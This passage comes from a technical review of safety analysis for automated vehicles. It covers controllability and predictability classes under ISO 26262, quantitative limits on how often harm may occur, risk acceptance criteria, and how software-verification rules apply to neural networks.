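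Intent clarity measures how sure an observer would be about the vehicle's next manoeuvre. The score is 1 − H/log|G|, where H is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and |G| is the number of manoeuvres considered. For a pedestrian judging whether a shuttle will yield, the score is 0 if both outcomes seem equally likely and 1 if the pedestrian is certain. A pedestrian who is 90% sure gives a score of 0.53. With four possible manoeuvres and the other 10% spread evenly over three of them, the same 90% gives 0.69. Engineers therefore have to fix the list of manoeuvres in advance, since they could otherwise raise the score by lengthening the list.

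This channel also has a time limit. If the pedestrian must decide within four seconds and needs 1.5 seconds to respond, the shuttle's intention must be clear within 2.5 seconds.

Signal consistency measures whether the vehicle's indicators and brake lights match its motion, including how long it signals before changing lanes. Kinematic surprise counts abrupt movements that have no valid explanation.

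Engineers assign each channel a class from P0 (within its limits) to P3 (systematic failure), using thresholds they declared beforehand. P1 allows isolated excursions beyond the limits if they are explained, and P2 means the channel fails in certain conditions or for certain observers. The overall class is that of the worst channel, so smooth movement does not offset bad signalling.

The kinematic channel doesn't quite measure what other people can anticipate. Braking hard for a hidden pedestrian doesn't count as a surprise, because it is justified. But a driver following behind may see no reason to brake, and is just as likely to crash into the back of the vehicle as if the braking were unjustified.

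A more serious problem is that the channels depend on the scene, the operating conditions and the type of observer, but not on the fault. Controllability concerns what people can do after a fault occurs. A shuttle that always yields smoothly would score well in normal driving, and pedestrians might trust it enough to step out early. If a fault then stops it from braking, that trust could make an accident more likely. To support a controllability rating, engineers would have to measure predictability while the fault is present.

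Shinde and colleagues do address the risk that developers might train the planning software to score well on these channels and then present the scores as evidence of safety. A trained planner could, for example, commit to a manoeuvre early because that looks clear, and then struggle to abandon it. They therefore require an independent monitor to evaluate how the vehicle actually behaves.

### Combining the two classes

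The combined controllability class, C_u, starts from the transferability class and adds a penalty for poor predictability:

C_u = min(3, T + penalty)

The penalty is 0 for P0 and P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. This gives:

| | P0 or P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T0** | C0 | C1 | C2 |
| **T1** | C1 | C2 | C3 |
| **T2** | C2 | C3 | C3 |
| **T3** | C3 | C3 | C3 |

Suppose a city shuttle's main computer can fail, but a second computer usually pulls the shuttle over in time, so the fallback is T1. Three of the predictability channels are within their limits, but the fourth is P2 because cyclists at some junctions can't tell whether the shuttle will yield. The overall predictability class is therefore P2, and C_u = 1 + 1 = 2. For an event with S3 and E4, the sum is 9, which corresponds to ASIL C instead of the ASIL D that C3 would give. If the engineers make it clearer whether the shuttle will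 yield and reach P1, C_u falls to 1 and the event is rated ASIL B.

With a T0 fallback and P1, C_u would be 0. Any zero in the ASIL table means QM, which requires only ordinary quality management. A failure that could kill people and can arise on almost every drive would get this low rating solely because of the fallback.

Shinde and colleagues give transferability more weight because engineers can test a fallback under controlled conditions, whereas evidence about human observers is less certain. They describe the formula as illustrative and suggest two alternatives: a table that experts draw up for each type of scenario, or a rule that takes the worse of the two classes. The worse-class rule is not always stricter than the formula, although they call it conservative. For T0 and P3 it gives C3 where the formula gives C2, but for T2 and P2 it gives C2 where the formula gives C3. At S3 and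 E4, each difference changes the ASIL by one level.

Nobody has yet calibrated the formula or the thresholds. Shinde and colleagues report no fault tests, simulations or observer studies, and they leave calibration and a comparison of the combination rules to future work. Two companies could therefore give the same vehicle different classes by choosing different thresholds. Reviewers could at least see the thresholds, which they usually can't when a team chooses C2 by expert judgement.

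### Does a good score lower the ASIL?

Shinde and colleagues describe C_u as supplementary evidence that does not replace the standard's controllability class or change how analysts determine an ASIL. They repeat in their limitations that they are not proposing lower ASILs for vehicles with good scores.

Other passages are hard to reconcile with this. They put C_u in the controllability column and use it with severity and exposure in the ASIL table. According to these passages, a low C_u is associated with lower ASILs, and C_u informs the choice of the standard controllability class. The suggested amendment to Part 9 would make controllability in risk classification an "enhanced" parameter represented by C_u.

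If C_u is only supplementary, the shuttle's event remains C3 and ASIL D, and the new classes only add information to the safety case. If C_u helps determine the controllability class, the event can become ASIL C or B. The amendments would need to specify which role C_u has.

Part 3 of ISO 26262 requires analysts to rate an item without its own safety mechanisms, and the resulting ASIL determines how carefully engineers must build those mechanisms. If a fallback lowers the ASIL before anyone has set requirements for the fallback, the argument is circular.

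Shinde and colleagues try to prevent this by not letting engineers count a fallback twice. If a fallback has improved the controllability rating, engineers can't also use it as a safety measure to meet the resulting ASIL. They allow an exception if the fallback's availability is part of the item definition and the assumptions behind the hazardous event justify it.

Suppose a driverless car's main steering motor can fail, and a backup can steer by braking the wheels on one side. Under the existing method, this event is rated S3, E4 and C3, which makes it ASIL D. If the two systems are sufficiently independent, ASIL decomposition lets the carmaker develop each to ASIL B. If a T1 fallback with good predictability instead counts as C1, the event becomes ASIL B. The main steering must then meet ASIL B alone, because of the ban on splitting that requirement into two ASIL A requirements.

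In both cases the main steering is rated ASIL B. The backup has an ASIL B requirement under the existing method but none under the new one, even though the lower rating depends on the backup. Test results would show how often the backup worked for the faults engineers tried, but they would not replace the reviews and design rules that an ASIL requires to prevent other faults. The ban therefore limits the credit given for one fallback but doesn't remove the circularity.

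The exception weakens the ban further. A level 4 vehicle must by definition reach a safe state without human help, so its fallback will nearly always be part of the item definition. The only safeguard is the requirement to justify the exception, and Shinde and colleagues give no test for judging the justification.

Other analysts already use looser definitions. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) defines controllability as the ability of "the driver or system" to prevent or mitigate the hazard. Under that wording, almost any safety mechanism could lower the ASIL that is meant to set its own requirements. Transferability is safer to use later, as evidence that a fallback meets an ASIL that engineers set without counting on that fallback.

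### Modelling who is in control

An alternative is to find out where control breaks down before rating it. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020), in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Highly Automated Driving Safety*, started from an older model in which the driver is a single box in the vehicle's control loop. They replaced the box with three levels: strategy, such as choosing a route; manoeuvring, such as negotiating a junction; and control, such as steering and braking. A human or a machine can perform tasks at each level. They also added blocks for what the human and the machine each sense and how each represents the surroundings, because their representations of the same road may be quite different.

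Analysts ask who performs each driving task, who monitors it and who could notice danger and act. Monkhouse and colleagues tried this on adaptive cruise control (level 1), cruise control with lane centring (level 2) and a traffic-jam assistant (level 3). When another car cuts in, their cruise control brakes only once that car is well into the lane, later than an attentive driver would. The traffic-jam assistant affected 8 of 26 groups of driving tasks. They also found that their task list, taken from manual driving, lacked tasks such as monitoring the automation and judging when to use it.

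Audi offered a traffic-jam assistant on both its Q2 and Q7 models, but only the Q7's could follow a line of cars around a stranded vehicle. A driver who learned what to expect from one model could be wrong about the other.

The model can help engineers find causes of hazards that a controllability class would miss. But it doesn't produce a class, so they would still need another way to set an ASIL. Monkhouse and colleagues also acknowledge that it leaves out timing and has no method of analysis to go with it. Monkhouse later developed a method and tried it on a level 4 system with engineers at Oxbotica, a British developer of driverless vehicles. That work still left out how other road users behave, which matters most when the vehicle is empty.

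She did note that a remote operator, who helps when the vehicle is stuck, might intervene. The operator may have a poor view of the road, and even the angle from which they see the vehicle could affect how well they judge distance. Analysts should not assume that a remote operator has the same control as a driver in the seat.

### Rating the risk while driving

Khastgir, Sivencrona and colleagues (2017), in *Introducing ASIL inspired dynamic tactical safety decision framework for automated vehicles*, proposed that the vehicle should continuously rate severity, exposure and controllability and change its driving to reduce the resulting risk. They took the idea from the chemical industry, where some researchers update risk estimates as conditions in a plant change.

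Their example is a car with adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking. It is travelling at 72 km/h, 40 metres behind one car and 20 metres ahead of another. The radar mistakes water spray for a vehicle, and the car brakes at 0.8 g, close to an emergency stop. They rate the hazard S3, E4 and C3, which gives ASIL D. C3 looks right, because a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard would need a gap about 10 metres longer.

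If the car speeds up and draws away from the one behind, severity falls to S2 and controllability to C2. Exposure stays at E4, so the three ratings add up to 8, which gives ASIL B. But speeding up also brings the car closer to the one in front. Khastgir and colleagues acknowledge that the two dangers require opposite actions and that the vehicle would have to balance them.

Calling the result a real-time ASIL is misleading, because speeding up does not change how a supplier developed the brake controller. Exposure is also awkward to rate during a drive, because the situation has already arisen when the vehicle calculates the rating. The result is a risk score for choosing the next action, and the carmaker would still need a conventional HARA before building the vehicle.

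The score would also be only as good as its rules, which come from the earlier experiment with safety experts. A vehicle that followed the flawed controllability rules could sometimes reduce its calculated risk by accelerating towards an obstacle. The proposal also adds a demanding component, because the system that detects hazardous events would itself have to meet ASIL D. So far, the proposal is supported only by a preliminary worked example of a driver-assistance system.

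One advantage over a fixed rating is that the vehicle could slow down or leave more space and keep driving when conditions get worse, instead of switching off. That could be valuable in a driverless vehicle, where switching off may leave nobody in control.

### Always choosing C3

The simplest option is to rate every hazardous event in a driverless vehicle C3. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability ratings will generally rise to C3 from automation level 3 upwards, because the person on board may be unable to drive, for example through blindness or lack of training. With this option, analysts need no new measurements and don't have to predict how a startled pedestrian will react. The rating ignores the fallback, so the fallback can't lower its own ASIL, but engineers can still use it to meet the safety goal.

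High ratings are expensive because they make hardware requirements stricter and can do the same for software. Moving from ASIL B to ASIL D reduces the target for random hardware failures from 100 FIT to 10. When several programs share a computer, all of them must meet the highest ASIL among them unless engineers show that they can't interfere with one another. Driverless vehicles tend to run their software on a few powerful computers, so a single ASIL D function could mean that much of the other code must meet ASIL D too.

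For some vehicles, the extra cost would bring little extra safety. Stolte and colleagues considered a case in which their slow roadworks truck follows its leading vehicle at the wrong offset and sticks out into the motorway lane. They rated this S3 and E4 but C0, which gives QM, because the truck's warning device is on and it otherwise moves as intended, so motorists can avoid it. With C3 it would be ASIL D, because the rating would not count motorists' ability to see the truck's warning lights and avoid it.

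Always choosing C3 also hides how well a fallback works. Engineers need the kind of evidence Shinde and colleagues describe, regardless of where they record it, to distinguish a truck that regularly finds a place to pull over from one that often has to stop in its lane.

C3 is therefore a sensible starting point for driverless vehicles. Analysts should lower the rating only when they can show that people outside the vehicle would notice the failure and have time to avoid harm. For the roadworks truck, they could measure how early approaching drivers recognise that it is in their lane, instead of relying on expert judgement as the hazard analysis did. They should measure this with the fault present and leave the truck's own fallback out of the rating.

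## Replacing the table: limits on how often harm may occur

Rating every hazardous event C3 settles only one of the table's three inputs. Analysts still have to list the situations a driverless vehicle might meet and judge how often each arises. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) argues that both tasks become impractical for an automated driving system and proposes replacing the table with limits on how often people may be hurt. *ESPLANADE* (Warg, 2020) lists Volvo Cars and the suppliers Aptiv and Veoneer among the partners in the Swedish project that developed the method.

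### Why the standard analysis breaks down

Warg and colleagues begin with the number of situations that analysts must consider. A brake controller has a narrow job, so engineers can list the conditions in which its failure matters. A self-driving vehicle can meet almost any combination of road, weather and behaviour, and analysts who overlook one may also miss a safety goal. Stolte and colleagues could work through the situations for their roadworks truck, which drives slowly along the hard shoulder, but Warg and colleagues doubt that such methods would scale to more advanced systems.

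Exposure is a problem too. For an ordinary car, analysts can estimate it from statistics on how people drive. But a driverless vehicle's own decisions, such as slowing down beside parked cars or leaving a longer gap, partly determine its exposure. Using the exposure rating to set the system's requirements is therefore circular.

Hazards also become hard to separate from situations. Suppose a fault in an electronic braking system limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt, about half of what good brakes achieve. This is a hazard with a human driver, because the driver expects full braking and may discover the loss only when someone steps into the road. Analysts can then ask how often drivers need to brake much harder than 4 m/s².

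A driverless car that detects the fault can compensate by slowing down. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres if it brakes at 8 m/s², and in about 24 metres at 4 m/s². If the car with weak brakes slows to 35 km/h, it can again stop in about 12 metres. If its developers also programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it should rarely need more than 4 m/s² anyway. Whether weak brakes are dangerous therefore depends on how the system drives.

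The last reason is that frequencies vary by time and place, while an exposure class applies throughout the operational design domain. Snow is seasonal, and pedestrians cross some streets far more often than others. A class chosen for the worst conditions makes the vehicle too cautious in all other conditions. Warg and colleagues prefer to let the vehicle use current information about its surroundings.

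### A budget for harm

Under the quantitative risk norm, engineers first define consequence classes and set a maximum frequency for each. Warg and colleagues illustrate this with six classes. Three cover injuries of increasing severity, and three cover lesser events, such as dented bodywork or another driver having to brake hard.

The engineers then sort every conceivable incident into types that don't overlap. In one example, passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h is one type, hitting a pedestrian at less than 10 km/h is another, and hitting one at 10 to 70 km/h is a third. Two types are worth separating only if their likely injuries differ and engineers can design for the difference. Separate types for impacts at 17 and 19 km/h would be pointless because the injuries hardly differ. A separate type for pedestrians with haemophilia would also be pointless because the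 vehicle can't recognise them.

Each type becomes one safety goal, with a maximum frequency in place of an ASIL. For example, the vehicle must keep collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at under 10 km/h below a stated rate. The goals together must satisfy this condition for every consequence class *j*:

f₁p₁ⱼ + f₂p₂ⱼ + … + fₙpₙⱼ < Lⱼ

Here fₖ is the maximum frequency of incident type *k*, pₖⱼ is the share of those incidents with consequences in class *j*, and Lⱼ is the limit for that class.

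The following budget for a city shuttle uses invented numbers, in events per billion hours of driving. Each incident counts once, under the worst injury it causes.

| Incident type | Maximum frequency | Light injury | Serious injury | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist below 10 km/h | 200 | 140 | 60 | 0 |
| Hits a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more | 20 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
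| Hits a vehicle or object | 800 | 400 | 20 | 2 |
| Any other incident | 100 | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **594** | **95** | **9** |
| **Limit** | | **1,000** | **100** | **10** |

The budget holds because every total is below its limit. Suppose the engineers cannot reduce the faster pedestrian collisions below 30. Deaths rise to 12, which is over the limit. They could lower the shuttle's speed so that 20% of these collisions are fatal instead of 30%, which brings deaths back to 9. But if the people who survive are seriously injured, the total for serious injuries rises to 103, and the engineers also have to reduce the slower collisions.

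A collision counts toward the limit whether a flipped bit, a coding error or a network's poor performance at dusk caused it. One limit can therefore apply to both the faults covered by ISO 26262 and the functional insufficiencies covered by ISO 21448. Because the limits don't depend on the design, a company can also use them for a family of vehicles.

Warg and colleagues say that this makes the set of safety goals complete by definition. The list is complete, since the "any other incident" row covers whatever the other rows leave out, but engineers still have to find out what belongs in that row and how often it happens. Their method moves the analysis of situations to the design stage, and a situation overlooked there can still lead to harm.

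### Estimating rates from recorded driving

To check a design against a budget, engineers need to estimate how often it will cause each kind of harm. *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) makes such estimates for adaptive cruise control, with a human driver as backup. It uses 63 hours of recordings from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove a 50 km route six times in a car with three radars and a camera.

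They searched the recordings for three scenarios and counted how often each occurred. For each scenario, they fitted a probability distribution to quantities such as speed and the gap between cars, and simulated 10,000 random variations. Collisions were rare, so they ran further simulations concentrated around the 200 most critical variations and weighted the results to correct for this selection. They used a published model, fitted to 1,406 rear-end crashes, to estimate the probability that a collision would cause at least a moderate injury.

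| Scenario | Encounters per hour | Hours per injury, with driver as backup | Hours per injury, without backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 175,000 | 4,300 |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 57,000 | About the same |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 1.3 billion | 10,000 |

The last column is the product of their exposure and severity figures. In the simulations, the driver prevented almost every injury when approaching a slower car but almost none when another car cut in. Removing the driver makes the slower-car scenario more than 100,000 times as dangerous. A real driverless system would be more capable than this cruise control, so the figures are of little use for estimating the risk from robotaxis. They do show that a good safety record achieved with a driver's help can be a very misleading guide to how safe a system would be without one.

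When de Gelder and colleagues limited braking to 3 m/s², the risk from a car braking ahead rose about 50-fold. The simulated cruise control keeps the same gap however weak the brakes are. A system that detected the reduced braking and dropped back could avoid much of that increase, as Warg and colleagues argue. The recordings also support their point about varying frequencies, because the number of encounters per hour did not fit the Poisson distribution expected if encounters occurred independently at a constant rate.

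The method can also include faults, because engineers can inject a malfunction into the simulated sensors, software or vehicle. But the estimates depend on the quality of the data and the simulation. The recordings came from one route, in daylight and good weather. The most dangerous cut-ins lie at the edge of the fitted distribution, where the 297 recorded cut-ins provide little information. For the slower-car scenario with a driver, the uncertainty was almost as large as the estimate. De Gelder and colleagues also note that a full assessment would probably need more than the 67 scenario categories in an existing catalogue.

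### Driving within the limits

A vehicle can also use the limits to decide how to drive, an approach known as precautionary safety. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) shows how to turn a limit into a requirement for a single encounter. Engineers divide the permitted frequency of collisions by the frequency of the situation that could cause them.

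In the invented budget, the shuttle may hit a pedestrian or cyclist at 10 km/h or more once per 50 million hours. If someone steps out in front of it once per 1,000 hours, it may hit at most one in 50,000 of those people at that speed or faster. Near a school, where this might happen once per 100 hours, the limit becomes one in 500,000, and the shuttle has to slow down. On a quiet road, where it happens once per 10,000 hours, one in 5,000 is enough. The hourly risk is the same in all three cases, but a person who steps out on the quiet road is more likely to be hit.

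*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues, 2026) develops this into a general method. Three of the five authors work at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. The framework constrains the planning software according to the vehicle's current capabilities, the conditions, what other road users tend to do and how well they could avoid a collision. The constraints change as the vehicle drives.

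Gyllenhammar and colleagues simulated a jaywalking pedestrian stepping in front of a vehicle that has another following close behind. Braking hard may save the pedestrian but cause a rear-end collision. If the only limit were on the number of collisions, the planner would count a light bump from behind the same as running someone over. They report safety benefits from setting separate limits for several levels of injury. The result supports Warg and colleagues' use of consequence classes, although it comes from simulations of only two types of collision. On real roads, the method also depends on accurate local statistics. If these understate how often people step out, the vehicle will drive too fast even though its calculated risk is within the limits.

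### A pedestrian crossing in Berlin

*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2023) recommends that companies state risks explicitly, whether or not they keep the ASIL table. It points out that ISO 26262 specifies neither the acceptable level of risk nor how much each safety measure reduces it. For driver assistance, engineers could use the human driver's abilities as a reference, because the driver could overrule the system. That reference is missing at SAE level 3 and above.

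They also separate how much risk a safety measure would remove if it always worked from its integrity, meaning how reliably it works. An ASIL combines the two. Emergency braking, for example, prevents some collisions, but some risk remains because it occasionally fails to act, and it adds new risk when it brakes for no reason. The total remaining risk must be below the accepted level.

Their example is a vehicle with a rule to stop for pedestrians near a marked crossing. A person who crosses the road some distance before the crossing doesn't trigger the rule, so the vehicle drives on even though nothing is broken. Warg and colleagues argue that an automated driving system needs no separate analysis of its intended function, because engineers can define that function as "drive safely from A to B", which is safe by definition. The Berlin example shows the weakness of that argument, because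 engineers eventually have to turn "safely" into specific behaviour and can get it wrong.

Salem and colleagues then assume a fleet of 1,000 vans in Berlin, each operating 22 hours a day. If each van has three near misses at crossings a year and one in 3,000 is fatal, the fleet kills one pedestrian a year, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving. Berlin recorded one pedestrian death at a marked crossing from 2006 to 2011. With about 8.6 billion kilometres driven each year at an average of 24 km/h, they estimate the rate for existing traffic at 4.64 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The vans' rate is about 270 times as high, so the engineers have to change the rule.

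The fleet figures are made up to illustrate the method, but the practical difficulty is real. The more narrowly a company defines an incident, the less accident data it has for setting a limit. The human rate here is based on a single death, so a 95% confidence interval for it would mean that the vans need to become anywhere from about 50 to 10,000 times safer.

### Who sets the limits

Someone has to set a limit on how often harm may occur, such as ten deaths per billion hours. Warg and colleagues do not specify this limit and expect society and customers to set it.

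ISO 21448 lists several ways to justify a limit on how often harm may occur, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. A company can aim for a positive risk balance, which means less risk than with human drivers. It can match a comparable system that people already accept, or reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. It can also compare the added risk with the lowest death rate from natural causes in any age group. These approaches can lead to very different limits. Even "safer than human drivers" is vague, and de Gelder and colleagues cite a suggestion that the public would want automated vehicles to be four to five times as safe.

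The 2024 draft of ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, defines a risk acceptance criterion as one that represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. The criterion can be qualitative or quantitative, such as a maximum number of incidents per hour. The published edition (2025) has a clause on defining these criteria. One of its example solutions combines a quantitative criterion with a classification of incidents, as Warg and colleagues do.

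EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, quoted by Salem and colleagues, requires manufacturers to define their own acceptance criteria and derive their validation targets from them. In the United States, Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, NHTSA enforces specific vehicle standards and acts on defects that pose an unreasonable risk, often after a pattern of incidents. It has not historically judged whether a vehicle reduces risk overall.

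Letting a manufacturer decide how many people its vehicles may kill is hard to defend. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that their method may seem controversial for this reason, but they reply that existing standards make the same decision implicitly. They adapt a diagram from ISO's 2005 working material in which the acceptable frequency of accidents falls as severity rises. A company using the ASIL table never has to state that frequency. If a company sets an explicit limit and publishes it, regulators and the public can challenge the number. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) argues that informed public acceptance requires this kind of disclosure, and notes that public debate had not yet produced agreed criteria.

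### Showing such low rates before deployment

A limit of ten deaths per billion hours is very hard to test. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below it, a company would need about 300 million hours of driving without a death. The 1,000 vans in the Berlin example would need 37 years to drive that many hours. A system with a true rate of nine deaths per billion hours, just inside the limit, would have only about a 7% chance of completing them without a death. A major software update could also make the earlier hours less relevant.

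Simulation makes the task more manageable, but the company must then show that the simulator and the data are reliable. Companies can also check more frequent events, such as near misses. If the limit on near misses were one per 10,000 hours, the same fleet could provide the 30,000 incident-free hours needed in less than two days. This would be useful evidence about deaths only if the company knew how many near misses there are for each death, a figure that Salem and colleagues had to assume.

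Koopman and Widen warn that much of the risk may come from many different hazards that are each very rare. Developers could remove every hazard they found in testing and still face many others after release. ISO 21448 nevertheless assumes that a vehicle has reached an acceptable level of risk when it goes on sale. UL 4600 allows for more uncertainty at that point and requires companies to keep measuring safety and correcting problems once vehicles are in use.

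Engineers can therefore use a frequency limit to guide the design and to reject a system that clearly exceeds it. Before deployment, however, they can't verify from driving data alone that a system meets a limit on deaths. A careful company would start with a small fleet under easy conditions and expand as evidence accumulates.

### From a vehicle's limit to one neural network

The limit of one collision per 50,000 people who step out applies to the whole shuttle. Suppose its camera network and a separate radar system each miss one such person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both systems miss the same person once in a million encounters, which leaves room for failures in planning and braking. Warg and colleagues see it as an advantage of using frequencies that several components can together meet a strict target, even if the target for each would correspond only to QM under ISO 26262.

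The calculation depends heavily on the camera and radar missing people independently. If the radar also misses 5% of the people the camera misses, perhaps because they are partly hidden behind a parked car, the combined rate is one in 20,000 and the shuttle fails the requirement. To rule this out, engineers have to test both systems on the same difficult encounters, because separate tests can't show how often both miss the same person.

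A neural network's errors on consecutive camera images are not independent. A network may process 20 images a second, but if it misses someone in an unusual coat in one image, it is likely to miss them in the next. Engineers therefore can't calculate the chance of missing a person for a full second by multiplying the error rates for individual images. They need to know how often the network misses a person for long enough to cause a collision on the streets where the vehicle will operate.

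Using frequencies solves a problem with ASILs. Under ISO 26262, an ASIL A safety goal can lead to requirements on thousands of software elements. Each element inherits ASIL A, even though there are now thousands of ways to violate the goal. If 1,000 elements could each cause the shuttle's faster pedestrian collisions, they would have to share the limit of 20 per billion hours, an average of 0.02 each.

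But no test could demonstrate a rate of 0.02 per billion hours for a piece of software, so engineers would still need evidence from reviews and development methods. Warg and colleagues accept this and say that the ISO 26262 criteria for systematic faults would still apply. Many of those criteria depend on the ASIL, however, and the risk norm doesn't produce one. A company would have to decide which ASIL corresponds to which frequency, or choose the methods another way.

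### Harm that a total can hide

Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, argue that an acceptable total risk is not enough. They imagine an automated driving system that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 1,000 people used to die each year, including 200 pedestrians, 500 would die with the new system, including 400 pedestrians. Some people would object even though fewer people died.

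The shuttle's budget has the same weakness, because six of the nine deaths it permits would come from collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Warg and colleagues write that it would hardly be acceptable to assign all the permitted deaths to collisions with children on the grounds that those are harder to avoid. But their condition allows this, because it limits only the total for each class. Engineers could add a separate limit for each group of road users without changing the method.

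Other problems are harder to express as a frequency of injuries. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work. In some cases, a vehicle that could not handle a situation stopped to avoid a crash and blocked an emergency crew. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that no one definitively showed that these incidents had harmed anyone, but delaying fire engines can lead to deaths. Eleven of the 74 incidents took place around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district, and this pattern raises a question of fairness even though each incident might seem minor.

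Koopman and Widen therefore propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints. A company would support its claim to meet them with a safety case. One constraint would limit total risk. Others could include obeying traffic laws, keeping out of the way of emergency vehicles and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. They would also broaden "loss" to include damage to property, the environment and society.

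Warg and colleagues are wary of rules as safety goals. They argue that a rule such as keeping to the speed limit may not reduce accidents, and that no one could show that a list of such rules is complete. Their argument is a good reason to keep the frequency limits, but it doesn't answer the objection about fairness or the law. Suppose rolling through empty junctions instead of halting at stop signs reduced rear-end collisions. A vehicle that rolled through might stay within its injury budget, but it would still be breaking the law, and Koopman and Widen expect many people to consider the risk unreasonable. Their definitions require companies to identify the people a constraint is meant to protect, but don't establish whose constraint should prevail when two conflict.

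## How the standard's software rules fit a trained network, and how software faults are found

A company has to find the systematic faults in its vehicles' software whether it keeps the ASIL table or instead limits how often the vehicles may cause harm. Part 6 of ISO 26262 covers this work, but its methods assume that engineers write a program line by line or generate it from a detailed model. A neural network fits this assumption badly because most of its behaviour comes from weights set by a training procedure.

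### Requirements, reviews and coverage

Part 6 of the standard (ISO, 2018) sets requirements for each step of software development, down to the design and testing of individual units. A unit is the smallest piece that engineers can test alone, often a single function. For each step, tables list methods and how strongly the standard recommends them at each ASIL. A company may replace a listed method with another if it explains why the replacement meets the same requirement.

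Engineers must be able to trace each safety requirement to the unit that implements it. In a brake controller, "release the pressure if a wheel locks" might trace to a forty-line function. In the shuttle's pedestrian detector, "report every person within 30 metres" traces only to the whole network. Engineers can't point to the weights that handle people in wheelchairs, so they can't tell by inspecting the network whether training left those people out.

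Part 6 also expects people to inspect the code. A reviewer can spot "greater than" where the design has "less than", but has nothing to compare 20 million weights with, and so wouldn't notice if a weight of 0.031 had changed places with one of −0.27.

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have run. ISO defines one common measure, branch coverage, as the percentage of control-flow branches that a test executes. An if-statement has two branches. If the tests of a brake controller never execute one of them, the engineers have either overlooked a situation or found code that no requirement calls for.

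A network's code has few branches because it performs much the same multiplications on every image. Many networks also set negative values to zero, but any image produces thousands of negative and thousands of positive values, so it exercises both outcomes of that branch. A single photograph of an empty road could therefore give 100% branch coverage of the arithmetic code without testing the network on a pedestrian.

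### The conflict in 2017 and 2018

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, identified five problems that machine learning creates for the standard. Their recommendations have fared unevenly since then:

| Problem | Recommendation in 2017 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on automation and lose skill, which can cause harm without a malfunction | Broaden the definition of a hazard | ISO 26262 still covers only malfunctions; ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse |
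| Networks have their own faults, for example in their layout or training set | Require tools designed to find them | ISO/PAS 8800 includes a model of AI errors and their causes |
| A training set takes the place of a specification | Accept partial specifications for perception, and set requirements for data | ISO/PAS 8800 covers both safety requirements and datasets |
| An end-to-end network has no stable parts to analyse | Allow machine learning only inside components | Some developers use end-to-end networks, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers all AI methods |
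| Many required techniques suit only hand-written code | State what a technique is for, instead of naming it | The 2018 edition of Part 6 still applies; ISO/PAS 8800 adds a gap analysis |

The analysis used the first edition of the standard, which lists 75 software techniques, 34 of them for units. About 40% of those 34 did not apply to a trained component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for two purposes has no counterpart in a network. Other techniques, such as testing values at the edge of the permitted range, applied unchanged. But most of the highly recommended techniques that applied were for the lower ASILs, so the standard fit trained components worst at the highest risk levels.

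Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, then separated two causes. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can read the finished network. They calculated what share of the standard's methods would survive each problem alone, counting highly recommended methods double:

| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
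|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable program | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable program | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian network has both problems. The paper gives no figure for the combination, but it can't be higher than 26% for verification or 52% for testing, because a method that fails with either problem also fails with both.

They also point out that Part 6 treats a failed software test differently from a hardware failure. Some random hardware failures are unavoidable, so a low rate is acceptable. But programmers can correct every software error they find, so each failed test calls for an assessment. A network that detects 99% of 10,000 pedestrians in a test has failed 100 times, and retraining it to detect those 100 may make it miss others.

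Swedish engineers from AB Volvo, Volvo Cars, two engineering firms and a research institute reached a similar conclusion in monthly workshops. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), which reports on the workshops, concludes that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature of DNNs" (deep neural networks). It recommends testing complete systems in simulation, learning from aerospace, and building a "safety cage" around the network, in which conventional software watches for conditions where the network can't be trusted.

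Borg and colleagues acknowledge that they put relevance to industry ahead of rigour in the workshops, and that other researchers could not replicate them. Their verdict is also a little too strong, because Part 6 lets a company justify other methods. In 2018, though, a company that wanted to replace code review with a review of its training data had little agreed guidance to show an assessor.

In a small follow-up study, *Automotive safety and machine learning*, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) asked two functional safety experts about seven unit-level methods that ISO 26262 highly recommends for ASIL D but that needed adapting for neural networks. The experts suggested placing requirements on the training process and the network's design instead of on its connections. Henriksson and colleagues consider branch coverage irrelevant for a network and would rather measure how much its output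 changes when the input changes slightly. Two interviews are weak evidence for changing an international standard, but ISO has since moved in the same direction by writing guidance on data and training.

Salay and Czarnecki consider simple rules, such as initialising variables before use, a poor fit for machine learning, while Henriksson and colleagues say they apply to units that include it. Both can be right, depending on what counts as the software, because the initialisation rule applies to the code that multiplies the weights but not to the weights themselves.

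### Are the weights code or data?

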